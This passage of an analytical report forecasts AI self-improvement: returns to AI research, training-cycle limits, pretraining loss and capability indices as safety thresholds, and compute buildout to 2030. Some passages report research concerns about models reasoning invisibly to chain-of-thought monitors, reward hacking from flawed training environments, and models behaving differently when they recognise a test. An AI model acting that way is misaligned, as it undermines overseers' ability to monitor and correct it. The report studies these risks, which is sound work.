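| Earlier progress has used up some of the easy gains | 1.2 |

The adjustments nearly cancel out, but each is large enough to change the answer. Forethought's 60% chance of acceleration comes from the share of its range for r that lies above 1, which is 58% on a logarithmic scale. Lowering every value by a quarter, as in the previous section's example of correcting for scale-dependent algorithms, would reduce the chance to 45%.

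Forethought then simulates what would happen after AI takes over all the research. It gives about a 60% chance that software alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten years into one. These are years of progress at the recent rate, from hardware and software combined. Software supplied about half of that progress, so it would have to advance six times as fast as before to produce three years of progress in one.

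Most of this speed comes from the initial jump. Forethought assumes that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able systems that think 30 times as fast, and that software progress then becomes 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. After that, progress accelerates only slightly at the central estimates. With duplicated work and the role of compute included, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last, compared with 89% in the simpler formula from the first section. The value of r also falls as software approaches its limits, reaching 1 a sixth of the way there.

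The initial jump depends heavily on σ. With Forethought's median inputs, the formula for σ = 1 gives a 15-fold jump, which Forethought reduces to 8-fold to be cautious. If σ were 0.5, the same workforce would speed up research less than twofold. The assumed value of σ also affects Forethought's condition for further acceleration.

### Did people or chips produce the gains?

The main objection to these estimates is that they measure r over a period when compute was also growing fast. If the number of researchers doubled while software efficiency doubled 1.4 times, r appears to be 1.4. But the additional chips may have caused some of that gain, and the number of chips would not keep growing in a software-only explosion.

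The formula for σ = 1 shows how large the error could be. Suppose labour and experiment compute have equal weight and both doubled over the period. Each then accounts for half the doublings in software efficiency, so doubling labour alone would have produced only 0.7 of a doubling. Equal growth is a fair approximation of recent years, since *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the growth of both staff and chips at around threefold a year.

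Forethought reduces r by only a quarter for this reason, from 4 to 3. If it halved r instead and applied the remaining adjustments in the same way, the final estimate would be about 0.8, and progress would slow after the initial jump.

Forethought's main reason for the smaller reduction is that the most important experiments are close in size to the largest training runs, so companies could not run more of them as compute grew because the training runs grew too. If so, additional chips explain less of past progress. But Whitfill and Wu found that, under the same assumption, labour cannot replace experiments, and in that case r does not matter. Forethought's other reason, that many improvements made after pretraining need few large experiments, does not rely on this assumption.

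The case for a smaller reduction in r is strongest if σ is well above 1, because AI labour can then eventually substitute for the missing chips, and r needs no reduction for fixed experiment compute. The right reduction could therefore be anywhere from zero to half. If labour and compute are strong complements, no reduction in r can make the estimate valid.

### Ways around a shortage of chips

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives several reasons why AI researchers might manage with a fixed number of chips. The most important is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a new algorithm lets researchers train a system like GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop can run experiments of that size. Suppose efficiency gains double both the AI workforce and the number of experiments the same chips can run. Research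 effort then doubles whatever the elasticity. If both inputs grew together in this way, every row of the first table would show a 100-fold gain.

This works only while the important experiments can use models of the same capability. If developers use each gain to train a more capable model, and experiments have to match that model, the saving disappears. Developers could postpone this by first using the gains to run existing models with less compute, which would give them a larger AI workforce. It is unclear how long they could continue, since some improvements may only show up in models near the frontier.

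A second possibility is to learn more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, an improvement in extrapolation gives only a one-time gain. If a company can learn from experiments a thousandth the size, it can run a thousand times as many, but compute still limits how fast research can go. To keep research accelerating, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. It may also be easier to predict how one design will perform at scale than to predict which of two designs will perform better, because an advantage in small models can shrink or grow in large ones.

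AI researchers might also waste fewer experiments. Forethought suggests that they could find bugs before a run begins, choose more informative tests, and stop a run as soon as the result is clear. In interviews for *AI 2027*, researchers thought that a tenth of the compute would slow them by only 40%, which is some evidence that such savings are possible. If each further tenfold cut had the same effect, 100 times as many researchers sharing the same chips would each work at 36% of their former speed. Together they would achieve 36 times as much as the original group, close to the 30-fold gain with σ at 2.

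Those were guesses about a modest change to familiar work, and the calculation ignores duplicated effort. A person who loses nine-tenths of their compute can drop the least useful experiments first. With only a millionth left, they would have to drop nearly all their experiments, so each further cut probably does more harm.

Finally, research could move towards methods that need little compute, such as prompting, fine-tuning, and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools or work with other models). Progress on these methods could be fast because AI could test many ideas a day. But Forethought acknowledges that the returns may diminish strongly while the underlying model stays the same.

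Together, these replies make a very low elasticity hard to believe, at least for the first tenfold or hundredfold increase in labour. They are much weaker evidence that a fixed stock of chips could support a millionfold increase.

### How long each generation takes

Even a company with plenty of experiment compute has to wait for its models to finish training, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. If AI systems that do research improve only when a new model replaces the old one, the time between models limits the speed of the feedback loop, however many researchers there are.

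If training runs take three months each and happen one after another, there can be at most four generations of models a year. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so fitting three years of progress into one would require a 1,000-fold gain. That is about 5.6-fold per generation, which seems possible. Fitting in ten years of progress would require more than 300-fold per generation. Training runs of this length are therefore a serious obstacle to the most extreme forecasts, but not to a large acceleration.

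Developers could also shorten training runs. In Forethought's example, a company that makes training 30 times more efficient could finish a run in a third of the time and still increase effective compute tenfold. Each new model would be a little less capable than it could have been, but it would start improving its successor sooner.

In a variant of its simulation, Forethought requires training time to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. If the pace would otherwise double after five doublings of software efficiency, it takes six in the variant, because the company uses one to shorten training. The chance of compressing three years of progress into one hardly changes. But the variant assumes that training can keep getting shorter, which may not be possible if models learn from tasks that take days or weeks. Developers might avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving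 the same model after pretraining, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

### Newer models of the feedback loop

Forethought's r combines two kinds of progress, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calls capability and efficiency. Capability improves when AI learns to do more of the tasks in AI research, and efficiency improves when it does the same tasks with less compute. The paper argues that an intelligence explosion needs both. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks that AI still cannot do. The company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks if only capability improves.

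Each kind of progress therefore has its own r, and the lower one determines whether research keeps accelerating. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, but according to the paper this figure should not be read as a probability. Efficiency had the lower r in 80% of simulations, and the rate of efficiency progress was by far the largest source of uncertainty.

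The efficiency figure is yearly efficiency growth divided by the growth of research staff, or 0.92 divided by 0.86 on a logarithmic scale. A small error in either could put it below 1. One of the four estimates behind the 0.92 counts only gains that work equally well at every scale, and on its own would give about 0.1. That is probably too low, because researchers could still find new algorithms suited to the hardware they already have. The model also includes only the inference compute that runs AI researchers, so it cannot show whether they would run short of compute for experiments.

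Cunningham and colleagues include both, along with training compute, data and human labour. They ask how much research effort must rise with each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index for progress to sustain itself. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so the next threefold gain in efficiency will require about three times the effort. A threefold gain adds roughly seven points to the index, so those seven points must make research about three times as productive, or about 15% more productive per point.

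Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI gave researchers no help then and makes them four times as productive now, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the self-improvement loop does not yet sustain itself, though they expect the gain from each point to grow.

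The gap between 9% and 15% makes that conclusion look more certain than it is. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the central estimate from Ho and colleagues, the required gain falls to just over 9%. At tenfold a year, another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, it falls to about 7%. However, the 9% figure for the actual gain is probably too high, because it relies on employees' own estimates and because faster staff do not speed up the experiments themselves. If total research effort only doubled over those 16 points, the gain would be about 4% a point, below all three thresholds.

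In practice, compute would also keep growing. More capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which a company can spend on chips for training, experiments and more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop, which could sustain acceleration even if software alone could not. In that case, hardware supply would again help determine the date.

AI companies could resolve much of the disagreement about σ. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and comparing how much progress they make. Since that would be expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

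## The case for measuring capability instead of compute

Forecasters count training compute and experiment compute because both lead to more capable models. If capability is what matters, one could measure it directly and base the threshold on it. That threshold would still apply to a developer that found a way to build a strong model with too little compute to reach a FLOP limit.

The two main measures of capability are pretraining loss, which describes a model before reinforcement learning, and benchmark scores, which describe the finished system. In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic both published their companies' loss figures, which AI developers rarely share, but disagreed about how much a safety limit could rely on them.

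### What pretraining loss captures

To measure loss, a developer runs the model on text it has not seen and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the loss is

L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a loss, L, of 0.69, using natural logarithms. Its perplexity, e^L, would be 2, which is the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI publishes log-perplexity, which is L.

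More FLOP, better algorithms and better data all lower the loss, so the loss reflects their combined effect. A forecaster who uses it doesn't have to divide past progress between hardware and software, which is the weakest step in estimating effective compute. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. This isn't a problem for forecasts based on loss, because a model trained with less compute can still have a low loss.

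In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to set shared safety standards. According to 机器之心, he reasons that loss sums up broad ability in one number and saturates less easily than benchmarks do. His other reasons are that it can give warning of abilities nobody has tested for yet, and that developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, a stage that may bring risks of its own.

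### OpenAI's loss curve and the proposed limits

Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed set of held-out data from OpenAI's codebase. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

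The recent part of the curve is much steeper. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

This makes it possible to calculate a date, as with a compute threshold. OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. If the steeper line continued, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the earlier rate, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70 and nearly two and a half years to reach 0.68. The steeper line covers less than a year, so it is a poor basis for extrapolating far.

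It may also exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from improvements made after pretraining. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, partly because newer models train on more code and OpenAI tests them on code. Anthropic's losses also fell faster in 2026, but only about twice as fast between April and November as over the previous three years. The sevenfold acceleration therefore probably reflects, in part, OpenAI's recovery from a long plateau.

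Pachocki's "common limits" would stop developers from going below a given loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He had explained in September why monitoring was a concern. OpenAI supervises its models largely by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. But Pachocki reported in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that models with better pretraining can do much more without writing anything out, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

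He names four weaknesses of a limit on perplexity:

- Developers' figures are hard to compare.
- Loss has no direct connection to tests that would tell anyone what to do.
- It misses progress made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows the floor, the loss that would remain however good the model became.

The floor matters because a model's ability probably depends on how far its loss is above the floor. Suppose loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70. That closes 38% of the gap if the floor is 0.60, but only 13% if it is 0.30. Under the scaling law in Epoch AI's Direct Approach, closing 38% of the gap with unchanged algorithms would take about 21 times the compute, and closing 13% would take 2.5 times. Two models whose losses differ by 0.06 could therefore differ greatly in ability or be almost equal, depending on the floor.

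### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own curve. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company has released, and to 0.225 for an internal model in November 2026. These figures can't be compared with OpenAI's because the companies test on different data.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but gives three drawbacks of using it as a limit. The most serious one for forecasting is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. The table lists losses alongside scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as 机器之心 reports them.

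| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

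A limit on loss anywhere between 0.902 and 0.876 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Score and loss don't consistently move together in Anthropic's models either. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose by 10.5 points with no change in loss. The internal models gained the same number of points between August and November 2026, but their loss fell by 0.013. The August model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score.

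Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily make its model's loss look worse. It could change how the learning rate declines at the end of training, add a second training objective, or stop using ordinary next-token prediction. The finished model might be just as good after reinforcement learning, and customers don't pay for a low loss. A developer that wanted a lower benchmark score would have to sell a worse product or lie about the score, and auditors would be more likely to catch that lie than a manipulated loss.

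He also objects that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a flaw in even one can teach a model to chase rewards. In an automated audit of four models given the same later training, the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, so better pretraining was associated with better behaviour. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. The largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which may explain some of the difference.

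Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about which stage of training to worry about. Pachocki fears models that reason without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan accepts that this happens but expects the models used as monitors to improve along with the models they monitor.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, including how involved people remain. Evaluators inside the companies would test unreleased models, and a developer would wait some days after finishing a new model before using it for AI research.

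### How much a limit on loss would slow progress

Two days before Kaplan did, AI Futures Project replied to Pachocki in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), which supports a limit on loss but considers other ways of slowing AI better. Its extreme example of gaming the limit is a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, yet its loss would be infinite, because the formula takes the logarithm of a zero probability whenever a Z comes next. Auditors would notice this at once, but they might find it harder to judge a company that changed its tokenizer or trained its models to predict several tokens at a time, since either change could have a legitimate purpose.

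Under a limit, companies could also keep improving their algorithms without using them in a large training run. If the limit then ended, or one company broke it, that company could quickly catch up with the old trend. Others could steal the unused algorithms in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict work on pretraining algorithms as well. Even without that restriction, they argue, a delay does net harm only if the harm from the later burst of progress outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

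Their most important point for self-improvement is that post-training alone (reinforcement learning and everything else a developer does after pretraining) could plausibly turn today's pretrained models into a Superhuman AI Researcher. If so, models have already reached the loss at which self-improvement can begin, and no future limit on loss would prevent it.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast models improve when loss stays the same. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each. He then fitted an equation of the form

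index score = a − b × loss + c × years

The last term is the yearly gain at a fixed loss, and c came to 6.9 points. The best open models were gaining 13.3 points a year in total, so about 52% of their progress would have continued even if loss had not fallen. The 95% interval for that share is 35% to 75%.

If a Superhuman AI Researcher needs 20 more points on the index, getting there would take 1.5 years at 13.3 points a year, the pace without a limit on loss, and 2.9 years at 6.9, the pace with one. Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the pace of progress, if his result also applies to the leading closed models, which he thinks is far from certain. Companies facing a limit would probably spend more on post-training than they did in his data, which would raise the slower pace. But an old pretrained model might also limit how much post-training can achieve, and the pace would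 then fall by more than half.

Ivanov measured loss on web text, on code and on a mixture of other material, and the choice made little difference to the result. This weakens Ord's suspicion that OpenAI's curve is mainly a product of testing on code, though the open models Ivanov used may differ from OpenAI's.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because loss misses so much, Kaplan wants a measure of finished models, and his main example is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale, much as Ho and colleagues did, so new models can be compared with old ones even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

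GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Epoch AI finds that the highest score rose by about 6 points a year among models without extended reasoning, and by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Pretraining loss does not reflect this change, because OpenAI's o1 has the same loss as GPT-4o.

机器之心 cites METR's finding that OpenAI's loss has been falling 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration in the index. Either reinforcement learning has yet to bring out the full value of the better pretrained models, or each further reduction in loss now adds less to benchmark scores. The first explanation would mean that a rapid gain in capability is still to come, so knowing which is right would help forecasters a lot.

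Scores near the frontier depend on who does the testing. Epoch AI and Anthropic give o3 about the same score, 147 and 149. For Claude Fable 5, Epoch AI reports 162 and Anthropic reports 170, a difference equal to about six months of progress at 14 points a year. Anthropic tests its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

The benchmarks behind the index also favour work that a computer can check. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four capability metrics, with the gains concentrated in programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning works best when answers are easy to check, and Pachocki says current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure. A rising index may therefore overstate progress towards a Superhuman AI Researcher, which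 must also decide what is worth studying.

Nobody knows what score such a system would have, because forecasters have no example to calibrate against. The same is true of loss. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve. Pachocki linked a loss of 0.76 to mathematical discoveries only after a model had made them, and his expectation for 0.70 to 0.68 doesn't include specific abilities. If the right index score is uncertain by 20 points, the date is uncertain by 1.4 years at the present rate of 14 points a year, and by 3.3 years if progress returns to 6 points a year. Measuring capability removes the need to estimate software efficiency, but the gap between today's systems and automated research remains as hard to judge as it was in FLOP.

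### Research ability is getting harder to test

One answer would be to test AI on research itself. METR has tried to do this for years but has struggled to make its tests keep pace with AI. Most of the tasks behind its original time-horizon measurements took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026). In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she judged her forecast much too conservative.

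She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally. Opus 4.6 succeeded at so many of the tasks that METR could not tell how much harder a task it could do, and the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers nearly 15 months of progress. Extrapolating from the low end would therefore give a very different date for an Automated Coder than extrapolating from the high end.

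METR responded in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests of public models on an enlarged set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR kept its basic method and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some of the new tasks require the kind of judgement AI research needs. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. In another, models graded philosophical arguments.

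Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker on tasks that need judgement than on coding. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models graded the arguments worse than people did.

These results are the best public evidence that models' coding ability is ahead of their research ability, and they give a reason to doubt forecasts that treat the two as the same. They are less helpful for setting a threshold. The longer tasks are hard enough that capable models sometimes fail again, but METR had to estimate how long they would take people, so part of the scale now rests on guesses. The evaluation-design task is too hard for current models, unlike the old coding tasks, which had become too easy. Every attempt failed, so there is no trend to extrapolate and no way to tell whether models are one generation away from success or ten. Researchers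 also have to spend time scoring each attempt, so METR can't easily repeat the task thousands of times as it can with a programming test.

Claude Opus 5 did about as well as human experts on P-Zero Research's verifiable tests of research taste, but designing an evaluation means finding a good question, which is closer to what a research director does.

### Compute, loss and capability tests compared

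| Measure | Earliest signal | How a developer could game it | How closely it tracks research ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Before the run begins | Hide chips or underreport the run | Weakly, and the relation changes as algorithms improve |
| Pretraining loss | Forecast from small runs, then measured after pretraining | Make it look worse at almost no cost | Better within one family of models, but misses reinforcement learning |
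| Capability tests | After reinforcement learning | Train for the tests, or submit a weakened model | Most closely, though best on tasks with checkable answers |

Compute gives the longest warning by far. Anyone can see data centres being built years before they train a model, and an inspector could check a reported FLOP total against the number of chips and the hours they ran. Loss gives months of warning at most, and capability tests give none unless evaluators have access to unreleased models. In November, Anthropic had a model that scored about seven points above any it had released, and outsiders learned of it only because Kaplan chose to publish.

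The risk of gaming depends on what the measurement is for. A company has little reason to falsify its loss while it uses the figure only to guide research, so Pachocki's curve is probably genuine. If the figure became a limit, the company would have a reason to understate its model's capability. Benchmark scores usually overstate capability, because companies want them high. Kaplan argues that nobody would weaken a product to lower its score, but this argument is somewhat weaker for a model that the company never sells. Evaluators with employee-level access could compare the model they test with the one the company's researchers use every day. The hardest case is a model that recognises a test and behaves differently during it, because even an honest company would then report the wrong score.

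How close a system is to being able to do research matters most for a safety limit, and Kaplan's combination of measures is better than a limit on loss alone. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise gives the share of model development done by AI at least as much weight as the usual performance measures. A company could observe that share without knowing which loss or index score corresponds to it.

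A forecast also needs a growth rate. The index rose by 6 points a year and then by 14, with no sign of the change in the earlier scores. A trend in scores cannot show what happens when the inputs behind it grow faster or slower, so AI Futures Project has good reason to keep effective compute in its model. Anyone who sets the threshold in index points and wants to predict a date more than a year or two away still has to estimate how many chips companies will be able to install.

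## How much computing power could exist by 2030

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI hardware with the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Every compute-based forecast of when self-improvement could begin depends on how fast that total grows, because training runs, experiments and AI researchers all draw on it.

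Epoch AI adds up different chips by comparing their peak speeds on 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that AI companies now use widely. Its *AI Chip Sales* counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, because each performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. But peak speed is an imperfect guide to useful work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold.

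The counts are estimates because chip companies seldom disclose how many chips they sell. Epoch AI mostly divides their revenue by estimated prices, and the true number for a given chip and quarter could easily be 1.5 times higher or lower. In one check, Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares the model's estimate of 2.54 million chips with a statement by Nvidia's chief executive that the company had shipped three million chips of its Blackwell generation by October 2025, excluding China.

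Chips also have to be installed before they can be used. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and if it takes two, about 12 million were.

### Two growth rates

Two of Epoch AI's growth rates appear often in forecasts. Emberson estimates that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (*Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*). In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the new capacity sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

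The two rates differ mainly because only the first includes the 2023 sales surge. Quarterly sales grew about sixfold that year, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The total can also grow faster than sales while it is still small. Companies started 2025 with fewer than 7 million H100-equivalents and bought about 13 million more, so the total tripled. They bought about 4.5 million of those in the last quarter, based on the shares in Voronoi's *Ranked*. If quarterly sales grow 2.5-fold a year from that level, companies will buy about 33 million in 2026 and the total will reach 53 million, or 2.6 times the previous year's. That matches the 2.6-fold growth that Epoch AI measured. If sales keep growing at the same rate, older chips will make up less of the total each year, and the total's annual growth will fall towards 2.5-fold.

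| End of year | Total grows 3.3-fold a year | Sales grow 2.5-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 66 million | 53 million |
| 2028 | 720 million | 340 million |
| 2030 | 7.8 billion | 2.1 billion |

The two growth rates lead to 2030 totals that differ almost fourfold. The higher rate is also uncertain. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% interval for it of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold a year, which would put the 2030 total between 2.9 billion and 23 billion.

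The lower rate is the better starting point, since it describes the market after the surge and fits the most recent year. That rate could still change. Epoch AI sees signs that growth has slowed further, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by July 2026. A new generation can add computing power faster than the number of chips grows. For example, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

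### How many chips a gigawatt can run

Most construction plans give capacity in gigawatts, so a forecaster has to convert gigawatts into chips. An H100 chip draws up to 0.7 kilowatts. A data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips, because servers, networking and cooling need power too. That makes 1.4 kilowatts per H100, so one gigawatt runs about 700,000 of them. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, is close to this ratio. Epoch AI put its capacity at the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s on about 1.1 gigawatts.

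Newer chips do more computation per watt. OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it rents, and Epoch AI estimated how many H100-equivalents they held.

| End of year | OpenAI's capacity | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 400,000 | 670,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million | 890,000 |

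*Financing the AI Buildout*, a draft by the economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) for the Brookings Institution, gives figures for a campus of Nvidia GB300 systems. A rack of 72 chips draws about 142 kilowatts, and cooling and other overheads add a fifth to that. A one-gigawatt campus could therefore run about 5,850 racks, or 420,000 chips. Each chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, so the campus would have the computing power of about a million H100s.

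Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that energy efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year. Records for single data centres imply the same rate. The largest site's computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year (doubling every seven months) and its power capacity 2.3-fold a year (doubling every ten months), so computing power per watt has grown about 1.4-fold a year.

If chips installed in 2026 provide a million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, those installed in 2028 would provide about 2 million and those installed in 2030 about 3.8 million. A forecaster who kept using 700,000 per gigawatt would underestimate the compute in a new 2030 data centre more than fivefold. The higher ratios apply only to new installations, since a data centre built in 2024 keeps its 2024 chips until its owner replaces them. The ratio also rises in jumps, with each new generation of chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*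 projected slower improvement, about 24% a year from 2023 to 2027, but a higher level in 2027, about 1.8 million per gigawatt compared with the 1.4 million implied here.

### Operating, under construction and planned

Headlines about the buildout often mix data centres that are running with ones that exist only on paper.

| Stage | Capacity | Estimate by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI data centres operating worldwide | about 30 GW | Epoch AI |
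| Data centres under construction | 60 GW | SemiAnalysis |
| US data centres finished by 2032 | 183 GW | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| US data centres finished after 2032 | a further 118 GW | Van Nieuwerburgh |

Aigazine's *AI data center power hits 30 GW* reports that the operating figure is close to the peak demand of New York State. Only the capacity in the first row can train or run AI systems today. The last two rows are projections from a list of projects that companies may still delay or drop.

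Epoch AI tracks 96 of the largest AI data centres with satellite images and permits. In the November 2026 update of AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*, which maps these sites, 76 were at least partly running and 20 had not started. The nine that used the most power together drew about 5.5 gigawatts, and their owners planned to reach 12.1 gigawatts by mid-2028. Microsoft's campus in Wisconsin, which is planned to grow from 0.4 to 2.7 gigawatts, accounts for more than a third of that increase. Five of the nine had not reached their planned capacity by the planned date. Construction may be late, or the buildings may be finished but not yet full of working servers.

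Epoch AI also records which site had the most computing power at each date, and its June 2026 projections extend into 2028.

| Date | Site | Company | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 100,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| July 2026 (projected) | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1.1 million |
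| October 2027 (projected) | Goodnight | Google | 2.0 million |
| November 2027 (projected) | Cedar Rapids | QTS | 3.5 million |
| January 2028 (projected) | Hyperion | Meta | 3.7 million |

Colossus 2 did become the largest site. The later rows are much less certain, because neither Cedar Rapids nor Hyperion had any chips running in spring 2026, and Epoch AI projects that Hyperion will grow from nothing to 3.7 million H100-equivalents in 13 months. Even if every project finishes on time, the largest site will fall behind the trend of doubling every seven months, which would reach about 5 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Companies can build a working data centre on empty land in under two years, so a larger site could still appear, but its builders would probably need to have started already.

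### The dispute over 2027

Forecasters disagree about how much capacity will open in 2027. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and data-centre industries, had forecast 43 gigawatts. Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter called that too aggressive and guessed about 25. In reply, SemiAnalysis raised its forecast to more than 50 in *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026).

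Their best evidence is 40 campuses that total more than 24 gigawatts and are all due in 2027. Most are more than half built, with cooling and electrical equipment already in place outside. They also count several hundred other sites at an advanced stage. If that is right, Gerstner's figure could be correct only if nearly all the other sites failed to open or many of the 40 ran late. He offered no data and described his number as a hunch.

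SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in predicting a large, fast buildout, because that is why clients pay for its site-by-site tracking. Its article repeatedly invites readers to buy the database behind the forecast, and nobody can check the forecast in detail without buying it. The firm does report delays, including one at an Oracle site in New Mexico, and says its model allows for them. But 50 gigawatts is about as much as the whole world had built up to 2024, so the forecast leaves little room for setbacks.

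Chip sales provide a separate check on these estimates. At a million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, the 33 million sold in 2026 need about 33 gigawatts. If sales grow 2.5-fold again in 2027 and energy efficiency improves by 40%, the new chips will need about 59 gigawatts, more than even SemiAnalysis expects to be built. If only 25 gigawatts are built, they could power about 35 million H100-equivalents, barely more than were sold in 2026. About 40 gigawatts seems more likely than either end of the disputed range, and would mean that growth in new computing capacity slows to less than twofold.

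### Chips and memory

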